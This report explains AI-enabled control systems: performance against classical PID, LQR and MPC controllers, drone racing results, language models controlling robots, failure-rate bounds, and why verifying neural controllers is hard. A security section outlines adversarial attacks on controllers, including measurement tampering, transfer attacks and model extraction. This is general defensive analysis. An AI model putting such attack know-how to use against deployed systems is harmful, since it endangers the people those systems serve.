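# Performance, guarantees, transparency and security in AI-enabled control systems

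## What is an AI-enabled control system, and what can be asked of it?

A control system is a machine or process together with whatever steers it, such as a room and its thermostat or an aircraft and its autopilot. Engineers have traditionally derived the steering rule by hand from equations that describe how the machine responds. An AI-enabled control system instead uses a learned rule, usually a neural network trained until it steers well. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the term this way and describes such controllers as arriving in aerospace, autonomous driving, healthcare monitoring and nuclear fusion. Good average performance is not enough in these fields, where operators and regulators also want evidence that the system will not fail, a way to check how it works, and some assurance that an attacker cannot make it harm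 the people it serves. These demands can conflict, because the controllers that perform best are often the hardest to prove safe, and the information that lets a regulator check a system can also help an attacker.

### The closed loop

Engineers call the thing under control the plant, whether it is a chemical reactor or a car. A list of numbers, the state, describes it at each moment; for a car these might be position, speed and acceleration. Sensors measure the state, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as the throttle and brakes carry the command out. In discrete time steps, with x for the state and u for the command, the arrangement is

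x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

The function f describes the physics of the plant, and π is the controller. Control courses such as the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* call π the control law, while machine learning researchers call it a policy.

Each command changes the state, and the new state changes the next command, so plant and controller form a closed loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a control textbook, warns that such a loop can become unstable if the designer is careless. Suppose a car's speed changes each second by exactly the commanded amount, and the controller commands half the difference between 30 m/s and the current speed. From 28 m/s the car goes to 29, then 29.5, and approaches 30. If the controller commands 2.5 times the difference instead, the same car goes to 33, then 25.5, then 36.75, moving further from 30 each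 time. The car has no fault, and every command pushes the speed in the right direction, so inspecting the controller alone cannot settle whether the system is safe.

### Hand-derived and learned controllers

The most common hand-derived controller is PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It works from the error e, the difference between the wanted value and the measured one:

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt.

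In a PID controller, the proportional term counteracts the current error, the integral term removes persistent error, and the derivative term corrects for where the error is heading. The gains on these three terms fully determine the controller. A linear-quadratic regulator is designed from a linear model of the plant and a cost that is quadratic in state and command. The rule that minimizes this cost is u = −Kx, where u is the command, x is the state, and K is a fixed matrix that the designer computes in advance.

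Model predictive control (MPC) does more of its computation while the plant is running. At every step it uses a model to predict the plant's behavior, searches for the sequence of commands that best meets its objective within stated limits, applies the first command and repeats the process. It has been a standard in various industries since the 1980s, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019). In an industry survey from the International Federation of Automatic Control, IFAC (2018), 91% of respondents rated the current impact of PID as high and 62% that of MPC. For future impact, the figures were 78% for PID and 85% for MPC. Learned controllers have to compete with these methods, which engineers have used for decades.

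In a neural controller, π is a neural network, which designers train in one of two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the network issues commands to a plant, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward after each. Training adjusts the network's weights to favour commands that bring a higher total reward. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) produced an emergency braking controller this way in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes cruise control networks from the same kind of training. In imitation learning, an existing controller acts as the teacher, and training reduces the difference between the network's commands and the teacher's on a collection of example states. MPC is a popular teacher because a network can usually produce a command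 faster than MPC can finish its search.

Neither method provides a guarantee. A reward can penalise tailgating, but training can still produce a controller that sometimes tailgates if the rest of the reward outweighs the penalty. A network that imitates an MPC controller only approximates its commands, and only at states like those in the training examples. The network also lacks the search that kept those commands within the limits.

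### An example: adaptive cruise control

A small benchmark, an adaptive cruise controller, illustrates these ideas. It comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" among programs that prove properties of control systems. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the first round for neural controllers, which included this problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round, which still uses it. In the benchmark, a car follows another in the same lane and should travel at a set speed while keeping a safe distance. The car in front then brakes.

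| Element | Value in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Network | five hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output neuron |
| Inputs | set speed (30 m/s), time gap (1.4 s), own speed, distance to the lead car, relative speed |
| Output | acceleration command, renewed every 0.1 s |
| Starting positions | lead car at 90 to 110 m, following car at 10 to 11 m |
| Starting speeds | lead car 32 to 32.2 m/s, following car 30 to 30.2 m/s |
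| Event | the lead car's acceleration command becomes −2 m/s² |
| Safety rule | distance ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s × own speed, throughout the next 5 s |

Each car's state consists of its position, speed v and acceleration a. The acceleration follows the command a_c with a short lag and a little air drag, da/dt = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v². The network has 1,821 weights and biases, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. Two of its five inputs, the set speed and the time gap, never change in the benchmark, so it effectively maps three varying inputs to one output.

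At 30 m/s the rule requires a distance of 52 m. Sasaki and colleagues ask whether a collision occurs, but the formal rule is much stricter, since a car following at 51 m breaks it without hitting anything. The rule is also easier to keep than it looks. In the worst case within the starting ranges, the cars are 79 m apart and the lead car is at its slowest. If the following car holds 30.2 m/s, the distance after five seconds is still about 67 m, some 15 m more than the rule requires, though the car would break the rule before seven seconds had passed. Within the five-second window, then, the difficulty lies almost entirely in the proof, which at least one tool completed in the 2026 round.

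### Four properties and how to measure them

*Performance* is how well the closed loop does its job. It is usually measured by a cost summed over a run, J = Σ c(x(t), u(t)), or by a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. For cruise control, c might be the squared deviation from 30 m/s plus a small penalty for harsh acceleration. A value of J means little unless it is compared with the value for another controller on the same plant, with the same cost function and starting states.

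A *guarantee*, in the full sense, is a proof that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set. Tran and colleagues give the standard form for their braking controller: for every starting state in a set X₀, the system's state satisfies the safety requirement at every step up to a limit k_max. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement. It can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Many verifiers compute the reachable set, which is all the states the closed loop can reach from X₀, and check that none of them is unsafe.

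The proof applies to a model of the plant, and small differences in the model can change the result. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a cruise control network trained on a linear car model was safe for some starting speeds of the lead car, but unsafe for all of them once the model included a small friction term.

When a proof is infeasible, the next best option is a probabilistic bound. If 1,000 independent runs from randomly chosen starting states produce no violation, then with 95% confidence the chance of a violation per run is below about 0.3%. This bound applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution, so it does not protect against an adversary who picks the worst one.

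A test record is weaker evidence than a proof or a bound. Shi and colleagues study falsification, a kind of testing in which an optimisation algorithm searches for an input that makes the system violate its specification. The search is usually guided by the smallest margin by which a run satisfies the specification. In the benchmark, this margin is about 15 m for the car that holds its speed, and a negative margin would mean a violation. One real counterexample refutes a claim of safety, but a search that finds none within its budget gives no estimate of what it missed. The ranking of proof, bound and test record assumes that all three concern the same model, because a drive on a real road can expose a fault that no proof about an idealised car would reveal.

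*Transparency* is disclosure to particular recipients, so it can be measured by listing who receives what. A regulator might get the network's weights and the proof, a driver a reason for each sudden braking, and the public a statement that the manufacturer has tested the system against attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies the release of a single yes-or-no fact, whether a model's owner has hardened it against attack.

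*Security* is a limit on what an adversary with stated access can cause. One common kind of attack alters what the controller measures, so that the command becomes u = π(x + δ), where δ is a disturbance of size at most ε. Security is then the worst outcome over all permitted δ. Fenaux and colleagues measure it for image classifiers as the accuracy lost under attack. For a controller, the natural counterparts are the rise in cost and the fall in the safety margin. Suppose a controller keeps the measured distance at exactly 52 m while the car travels at 30 m/s, and an attacker can shift the measurement by 2 m. The true distance can then be 50 m, which lowers the margin from zero to −2 m.

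Tampering with measurements is only one goal an attacker may have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks on availability, which stop a system from working, from attacks on integrity, which make it do the wrong thing, and attacks on privacy, which extract secrets such as the model itself. It also notes that many machine learning defences seem to work but have not been proven to. A proof that the cruise control rule holds for every starting state and every δ up to ε would be a security guarantee, but only against attackers who stay within that limit.

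### Interpretable and transparent are different things

Much of the literature uses "transparent" for a model that people can understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), for example, describes transparency as the opposite of a black box and includes in it whether a person can follow the entire model, its individual parts or the algorithm that trained it. That usage merges two properties that need to be separated here. A controller is interpretable if a person can follow how it decides, whereas transparency concerns whether anyone has been allowed to look.

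A controller can be interpretable without being public, and vice versa. A manufacturer can use a PID controller with three gains and keep the gains secret, which makes the controller interpretable to the firm's engineers and opaque to everyone else. Sasaki and colleagues have put their benchmarks online, so anybody can inspect all 1,821 numbers in the cruise control network, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about when the car will brake.

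*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) treats the first combination as a design goal. Its main example is lending. A lender has to give a rejected applicant the true reason for the decision, but does not want competitors to reconstruct its whole scoring rule from many such reasons. Similarly, the maker of a controller may have to give an accident investigator a truthful account of one braking decision without having to disclose every threshold in the design to the public.

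### What the attacker has

A security claim is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's access. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the weights.

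Fenaux and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker uses. White-box attacks use the model's parameters, and black-box attacks use queries to the model. Transfer attacks use neither. The attacker prepares the attack on a substitute model, typically one trained on the same data, and interacts with the real target only to deliver the result. A transfer attacker would often count as black-box under NIST's wording, but it is clearer to keep "black-box" for attacks that rely on queries, because a defender can sometimes limit queries.

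How realistic each attacker is depends on the product. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because companies guard their parameters, and they expect limits on the rate of queries to hinder black-box attacks. That reasoning suits a model behind a web service better than a controller inside a car that anyone can buy, because the car's owner can observe the controller's responses for as long as they like without a server limiting queries. White-box analysis is still worth doing because it tests the worst case. A defence that provably holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one who has the same means but knows less.

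An attacker's access can also grow during an attack. In model extraction, the attacker queries the target many times and trains a copy on its outputs. The attacker has white-box access to the copy and can use it to develop transfer attacks against the target. Zhong and colleagues argue that explanations could make extraction much more powerful, since a truthful explanation of one decision may reveal the outputs for a whole region of inputs.

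### Two tensions to test

If performance and guarantees conflict, then on the same plant, with the same cost function, the controllers that perform best should be the ones about which verifiers can prove least. A network that matched the best controller's performance and passed the same proof as a simple controller would be evidence against this conflict. How much performance does a designer give up for a proof, and can a better design reduce that loss?

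The conflict between transparency and security can be tested in a similar way, by holding the controller fixed and changing only what people are told about it. The test would measure how much more damage an attacker can do after a given disclosure, and whether that amount changes when only an auditor receives the disclosure.

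## How much better do learned controllers perform?

Requiring a guarantee lowers performance only where a learned controller would do better. Suppose a designer can prove safety only for a classical controller, meaning one that engineers derive from equations or that solves an optimisation problem as it runs. By choosing it, the designer gives up at most the difference in performance between it and the best learned controller, and a safeguard or a more readable design may recover part of that loss. The difference varies a great deal between tasks.

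### Drone racing

In drone racing, a four-rotor drone flies through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning with two classical controllers that use model predictive control (MPC). The first, trajectory tracking, follows a plan for the fastest possible flight, which takes hours to compute in advance. The second, contouring control, follows a path through the gates but sets its own speed, balancing progress against distance from the path.

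The team designed all three controllers on the same simple model of the drone. They tested each in simulation from 50 random starting positions, first on that model and then on one with more realistic aerodynamics. Finally, they flew a real drone. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
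| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was fastest on the model the team had designed it for, but on the real drone it crashed immediately after launch. A time-optimal plan uses all the motors' thrust, leaving none to correct errors. Earlier teams had made both classical methods work on real drones by flying more slowly. Tracking at reduced thrust succeeded every time with a lap of 6.12 s, and a hand-tuned contouring controller averaged 5.8 s. The learned controller's 5.35 s is 8 to 13% faster than those times, but its 85% success rate is worse than that of reduced-thrust tracking.

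In June 2022 the learned controller also beat three professional human pilots, using a motion-capture system that gave it almost perfect knowledge of its position. A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 allowed only onboard sensing. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the AI system that won both the time trial and the knockout rounds against human pilots. It came third when four AI drones flew together, because it had no way to avoid collisions. The system in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) came second in that event, after finishing third in the time trial. Each team brought its own vision software and had little practice time on the track, so these rankings compare whole systems and cannot isolate the effect of the controller.

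### Where the gain comes from

Song and colleagues ran two further experiments and found that the learned controller performed better because of its objective. In the first, they trained a network on exactly the cost function that the trajectory tracker minimises. MPC followed the plan more closely than the network did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. In the second, they used the same learning algorithm to train one network to follow the plan and another to make progress through the gates. The network trained to follow the plan failed on the realistic model, while the other passed every gate.

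The reward for gate progress at step k is

r(k) = |g − p(k−1)| − |g − p(k)| − 0.01·|ω(k)|,

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rate of rotation. A collision costs 10 points and finishing earns 10. Over the approach to a gate, the first two terms add up to the distance covered, however long the drone takes. Speed pays because training discounts later rewards. With a discount of 0.9 per step, covering 10 m in five steps of 2 m earns about 8.2 points, and ten steps of 1 m earn about 6.5. Nothing in the reward refers to a plan, so when a weak battery makes the planned flight impossible, the controller loses nothing by taking another route.

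A classical controller can use such an objective too, but conventional MPC solvers need a smooth cost, and gate progress jumps whenever the target switches to the next gate. *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (Zhao, Guan and Li, 2025) avoids this problem by sampling. At each step, its controller simulates thousands of random command sequences and averages them, weighting each sequence in proportion to exp(−J/λ), where J is the sequence's cost and a small λ favours the sequences with the lowest cost. On three simulated tracks, the controller took 2 to 4% longer than the computed optimum. On a real drone, it took 6.56 s against an optimum of 6.33 s. A conventional contouring controller flew the real track in 5.84 s but passed the gates less accurately, which may be how it beat the supposed optimum. The paper included no learned controller, so whether its method would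 match one is still unknown.

Learning has a second advantage when dynamics are hard to model. MPC needs an accurate model, and *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) notes that aerodynamic effects make this difficult to obtain for a drone in complex manoeuvres. Reinforcement learning can instead train on many slightly different drones, a technique called domain randomisation. Song and colleagues varied the thrust and drag in simulation. In one later flight, an old battery greatly reduced thrust, and the drone slowed down but completed its laps. However, *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) describes contouring methods as more consistent than learned ones over repeated real flights, at comparable lap times.

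The third source of gain is computing time, since a network replaces MPC's search with a single pass through its layers. This matters less in racing, where sending 50 commands per second leaves 20 ms to compute each one. On the drone's onboard computer, Zhao and colleagues measured 3 to 4 ms per command for the conventional solver and 6.7 ms for sampling. However, they had to cut the number of sampled sequences from 8,192 in simulation to 2,048 in flight, and they attribute the sampling method's weaker real-world results to that cut.

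In slower industrial processes, faster computation may be the main reason to use a neural network. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, lists a network that approximates MPC for regulating cooling towers among the laboratory's projects. Such a network gains little in control quality, because it copies a controller that was already near-optimal. It runs faster than MPC but slower than a simple linear controller. Shi and colleagues cite neural controllers that take 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear ones.

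### Where classical control is already optimal

For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, learning has nothing to gain. Take again the car whose speed changes each second by exactly the commanded amount, and let e be its deviation from 30 m/s. Then e(t+1) = e(t) + u(t), and a natural cost is J = Σ(e(t)² + u(t)²). The linear-quadratic regulator for this car is u = −0.618e. Completing the square gives, for any controller that eventually brings the deviation to zero,

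J = 1.618·e(0)² + 2.618·Σ(u(t) + 0.618·e(t))².

The first term depends only on the starting speed. The second is zero for the regulator and positive for any controller that issues a different command, so even a network with a million weights can at best match the regulator, which performs a single multiplication. A rough guess at the gain also does well here. Commanding half the deviation gives a cost of 1.667·e(0)², only 3% more than the optimum.

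Random disturbances that average to zero don't change the best gain. Many control loops in factories and buildings hold a temperature or a pressure near a fixed value, where the plant behaves almost linearly, so a well-tuned classical controller should be hard to beat there. The proof no longer applies when commands hit their limits, the plant departs from the linear model, or the real goal is not a quadratic cost, and all three are true of racing.

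Careful tuning can also close most of the gap on a drone, which is not a linear plant. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) studied a quadrotor with a fixed arm whose tip had to follow a moving target. They found that earlier comparisons had often favoured the learned controller. It was trained on the test flights and on the objective that the test measured, and it received information about the path ahead, whereas researchers had typically tuned the classical controller by hand while the drone hovered.

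Kunapuli and colleagues compared a neural controller with a classical one after optimizing both for the same reward. The neural controller is a network with layers of 256 units. The classical controller has two feedback loops, one for position and one for orientation, with eight gains in total, which were chosen by an automatic search. The two controllers performed about equally well in most tests. The network recovered faster from an initial disturbance and did better in agile flight, while the classical controller settled closer to the target and did better in slower tasks.

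This fits the racing results. Kunapuli and colleagues set path-following as the task, so the classical controller was already designed for the right goal. In a race, the path is only a stand-in for a fast lap, and the learned controller benefited from not having to follow one.

### General-purpose models as controllers

Language models, which developers train mainly on text, code and images, can now control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task for five episodes, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded in every scene of three tasks, which were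 playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Real robots show the same rapid but uneven progress. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot controllers, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Performance also depends heavily on how the model connects to the machine. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

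Few of these tests include a classical controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the AI data company Toloka, reports one that does. When the task was to pick out the right object, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of trials and a classical control system in 30%. Each episode cost about $5, and the team had to adjust the set-up for the model's slow responses. Choosing the right object partly depends on recognising it, so some of the gap probably reflects better perception rather than better control.

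The highest figure is a 96% success rate in a factory trial, reported in 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. The trial used Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. One model kept track of the work while another moved the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the trial lasted.

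### Success rates and rare failures

A 96% success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99.9%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%. Even if the true rate is exactly 96%, the robot fails one task in 25 on average, and if failures are independent, it completes 20 tasks in a row only 44% of the time. The rate is also the same whether the robot fails by dropping a bracket or by hitting a worker.

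A perfect record is also easy to overrate. If a controller fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n when n is large. Astra succeeded in all ten of its trials on the abacus. The approximation gives an upper bound of 30% and the exact calculation gives 26%, so its failure rate could still be one in four.

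Song and colleagues flew a more powerful drone for 15 laps without a crash, which gives an upper bound of about 18% on the failure rate per lap. But they flew the laps in five flights of three, and laps within a flight share a battery and conditions. Counting flights instead gives an upper bound of 45% per flight. By the same calculation, showing that a system fails less than once in a million hours would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one machine.

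Simulation can supply that many hours, but the bound then applies only to the simulated plant. The learned racing controller completed all 50 runs on the realistic drone model, so its failure rate on that model is below 6% with 95% confidence, but it failed 15% of the time on the real drone.

A bound also no longer applies once the controller changes. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, XDOF had recorded 143 valid attempts by various models to unfold a T-shirt, and none succeeded. The 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of about 2% on those models' success rate, but that bound did not apply to Astra, which managed the task. Similarly, a safety record's count of trials without a failure restarts from zero after the controller is retrained.

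Falsification finds rare failures more efficiently than random trials, but the number it finds depends on the search method. Shi and colleagues built a tool that fits one or a few linear controllers to the neural controller, searches for dangerous inputs using this substitute, which takes less computation to run, and concentrates on one safety requirement at a time. On eight control systems, it found 7.8 times as many violations as an established tool in the same time. When the older tool found no violations, its search may therefore just have been too slow.

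## Why is a neural controller hard to verify?

A verifier can detect the risk of rare failures without simulating millions of runs. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) simulated a neural controller flying a drone past an obstacle a million times and found seven collisions. A verifier computed a reachable set for the same drone that overlapped the obstacle, which revealed the danger without those simulations. But an overlap can also be a false alarm, because verifiers usually compute a set larger than the true one. A proof succeeds only if the computed set is close to the true set, and neural networks make this difficult.

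### Neurons that are on or off

Many neural controllers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z), so it is on when z is positive and off, with an output of 0, when z is negative. If we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a single linear function, and checking a linear property of it is routine.

Verification is hard because some neurons have a z that can be positive or negative within the region under study. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce as many as 2ⁿ linear functions to check. For 128 neurons, that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The cruise control network has only 100 hidden neurons, but it runs 50 times in the five seconds that the safety rule covers, which makes 5,000 on-off choices.

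Most of these combinations may be impossible. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary. With d inputs, n boundaries divide the input space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 128 neurons, this gives at most 8,257 pieces with two inputs, but at most about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ with twelve.

Extra layers can multiply the pieces again. The function 2·ReLU(z) − 4·ReLU(z − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. Applying it k times in a row produces a zigzag of 2ᵏ straight pieces, even with one input and two neurons per layer. A closed loop can multiply pieces in the same way because it applies the same network repeatedly.

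### What worst-case hardness implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that you can confirm an input is unsafe by running the network once, but no known method always finds such an input, or rules it out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. In their version, you guess which neurons are on, and a linear program then either finds an unsafe input with that pattern or shows that none exists. The difficulty therefore comes only from the on-off pattern, and if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

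The other half of an NP-completeness proof shows that a fast verifier could solve other hard problems. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact construction. It starts from a logic puzzle with m clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let a network input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause whose three terms have values a, b and c, four ReLUs compute

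⅔·[ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

The result for each clause is ⅓ if at least one of its three terms is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds these values over all m clauses, so its output can reach m/3 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Inputs between 0 and 1 do not help it reach m/3, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below m/3 could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

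Verification remains hard even for restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended the result to any input region that has an interior. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proved it for networks with a single input and a single output. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the running time of simple enumeration scales with the number of inputs nearly as well as any method's can.

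These results imply that no verifier can always be correct, conclusive and fast unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which always reach an answer but can take exponential time, from incomplete ones, which run in polynomial time but sometimes cannot decide.

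The results do not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gave up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases. One property was that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The proofs were feasible because the verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search.

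Networks that are hard to verify can remain hard after small random changes to their weights. Soltanalian proved this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. If the encoded puzzle has m clauses, the noise changes the verifier's correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), so the network still encodes the puzzle. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every network with such noise. However, the theorem lets an adversary choose the original network, so experiments are still needed to show how hard it is to verify the networks that engineers actually train.

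### How verifiers avoid enumeration

A small example shows how the main techniques work. Let the plant be x′ = x + 0.5u, where x′ is the next state, and let the controller be a network with two neurons:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This network always outputs −x, so the state halves at every step. From a starting range of [−1, 1], the true range after one step is [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier has to work from the network itself, without this simplification.

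The simplest technique is *interval arithmetic*, which passes a range forward through each operation. Both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−1, 1] and x′ lies in [−1, 1] + 0.5·[−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5]. This range contains every possible next state, but it is 1.5 times as wide as the starting range when it should be half as wide. Interval arithmetic ignores how u depends on x, so it allows x = 1 with u = 1, although the controller would command u = −1 in that state.

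*Linear relaxation* preserves part of the relation between x and u by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies in [l, h], the bounds are:

| Range of z | Lower bound on ReLU(z) | Upper bound on ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| h ≤ 0 (always off) | 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ 0 (always on) | z | z |
| l < 0 < h (undecided) | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | h(z − l)/(h − l) |

In the example, both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1]. With α = 0.5, the bounds are 0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5. The next state is x′ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). An upper bound on x′ needs the lower line for ReLU(x), because that term has a minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(−x):

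x′ ≤ x − 0.5·(0.5x) + 0.5·(−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x + 0.25.

Exchanging the two lines gives x′ ≥ 0.5x − 0.25. Over the starting range, x′ therefore lies in [−0.75, 0.75].

The upper limit for a slope of α is 1 − 0.5α, so a slope of 0 gives [−1, 1] and a slope of 1 happens to give the exact range. Some verifiers adjust the slopes automatically to tighten the bounds. In larger networks, usually no choice of slopes makes the bounds exact.

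*Backward bound propagation* extends this substitution to many layers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading verifier does this. To find a lower bound, the verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last layer. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line and each with a negative weight by its upper line. It then rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer, collects terms and continues until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, so its minimum over a box of inputs is at a corner, which is easy to find.

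Collecting terms before computing a range lets opposing effects cancel, as when 0.25x is subtracted twice from x in the example. The lines require a range for every neuron's input, and the verifier can compute these ranges by applying the same procedure to each neuron in turn. One pass takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient during training.

If the bounds are still too loose, *branch-and-bound* splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 fixes each neuron as either on or off in each half. On [0, 1], the first neuron is on and the second is off, so x′ = 0.5x exactly and the range is [0, 0.5]. The other half gives [−0.5, 0], and the two ranges combine to give the exact answer, [−0.5, 0.5]. The split works because the bounds are linear. Interval arithmetic, by contrast, gives [−0.5, 1] and [−1, 0.5] on the same two halves, which together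 still cover [−1, 1].

A verifier can split a problem into cases by dividing an input's range, or by treating a neuron as on in one case and off in the other. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a method that splits on neurons. The tool that Li and colleagues describe first searches for a counterexample, then tries a single bounding pass, and starts splitting only if both are inconclusive. A common rule for choosing which input to split is to multiply the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, then halve the range of the input with the largest product.

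A verifier can use graphics processors to bound tens of thousands of parts of the problem at once. It discards each part as soon as the bounds prove the property, so it enumerates cases only where the bounds are too loose to prove it. In the worst case, the bounds are too loose almost everywhere, the number of parts grows exponentially, and the verifier runs out of time without returning an answer.

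### Why errors compound in closed loop

Verifying a closed loop means repeating the bounding step, using each computed range as the starting range for the next step. In the example, each method multiplies the width of the range by a constant factor at every step, so the width after ten steps is easy to calculate.

| Method | Bound after one step | Bound after ten steps | Overestimate after ten steps |
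|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | ±1.5 | ±57.7 | 59,049 times |
| Linear relaxation, slope 0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.056 | 58 times |
| Splitting at 0 (exact) | ±0.5 | ±0.001 | none |

Linear relaxation overestimates the range by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so after ten steps the overestimate is a factor of about 58. In larger networks, the growth can accelerate because a wider range means that more neurons could be either active or inactive and that the enclosing lines fit less closely, which widens the next range.

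How much this matters depends on the property being verified. If the state must stay within ±1.2, interval arithmetic fails to prove it at the first step, while linear relaxation succeeds. Linear relaxation also proves that the state never leaves [−1, 1], because its bound after one step, [−0.75, 0.75], lies inside the starting range and the same argument applies at every later step. But if the state must be within ±0.01 after ten steps, linear relaxation at this slope also fails to prove it, although the true state is ten times closer to zero than required.

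Verifying the network alone is easier than verifying the loop, which requires knowing how the command u depends on the state x as well as how large u can be. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of u, [−1, 1], which is enough to answer a question about the command's size. Linear relaxation with slope 0.5 gives a looser range, since its bounds −x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5 let u reach ±1.5. It does better in the loop because those bounds include the fact that the command opposes the state.

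The plant model also adds approximation error, because models of drones and cars contain products and sines that a verifier has to enclose between lines or planes. If a and b both lie in [−1, 1], the standard linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 when a and b are both zero, although the true product is 0.

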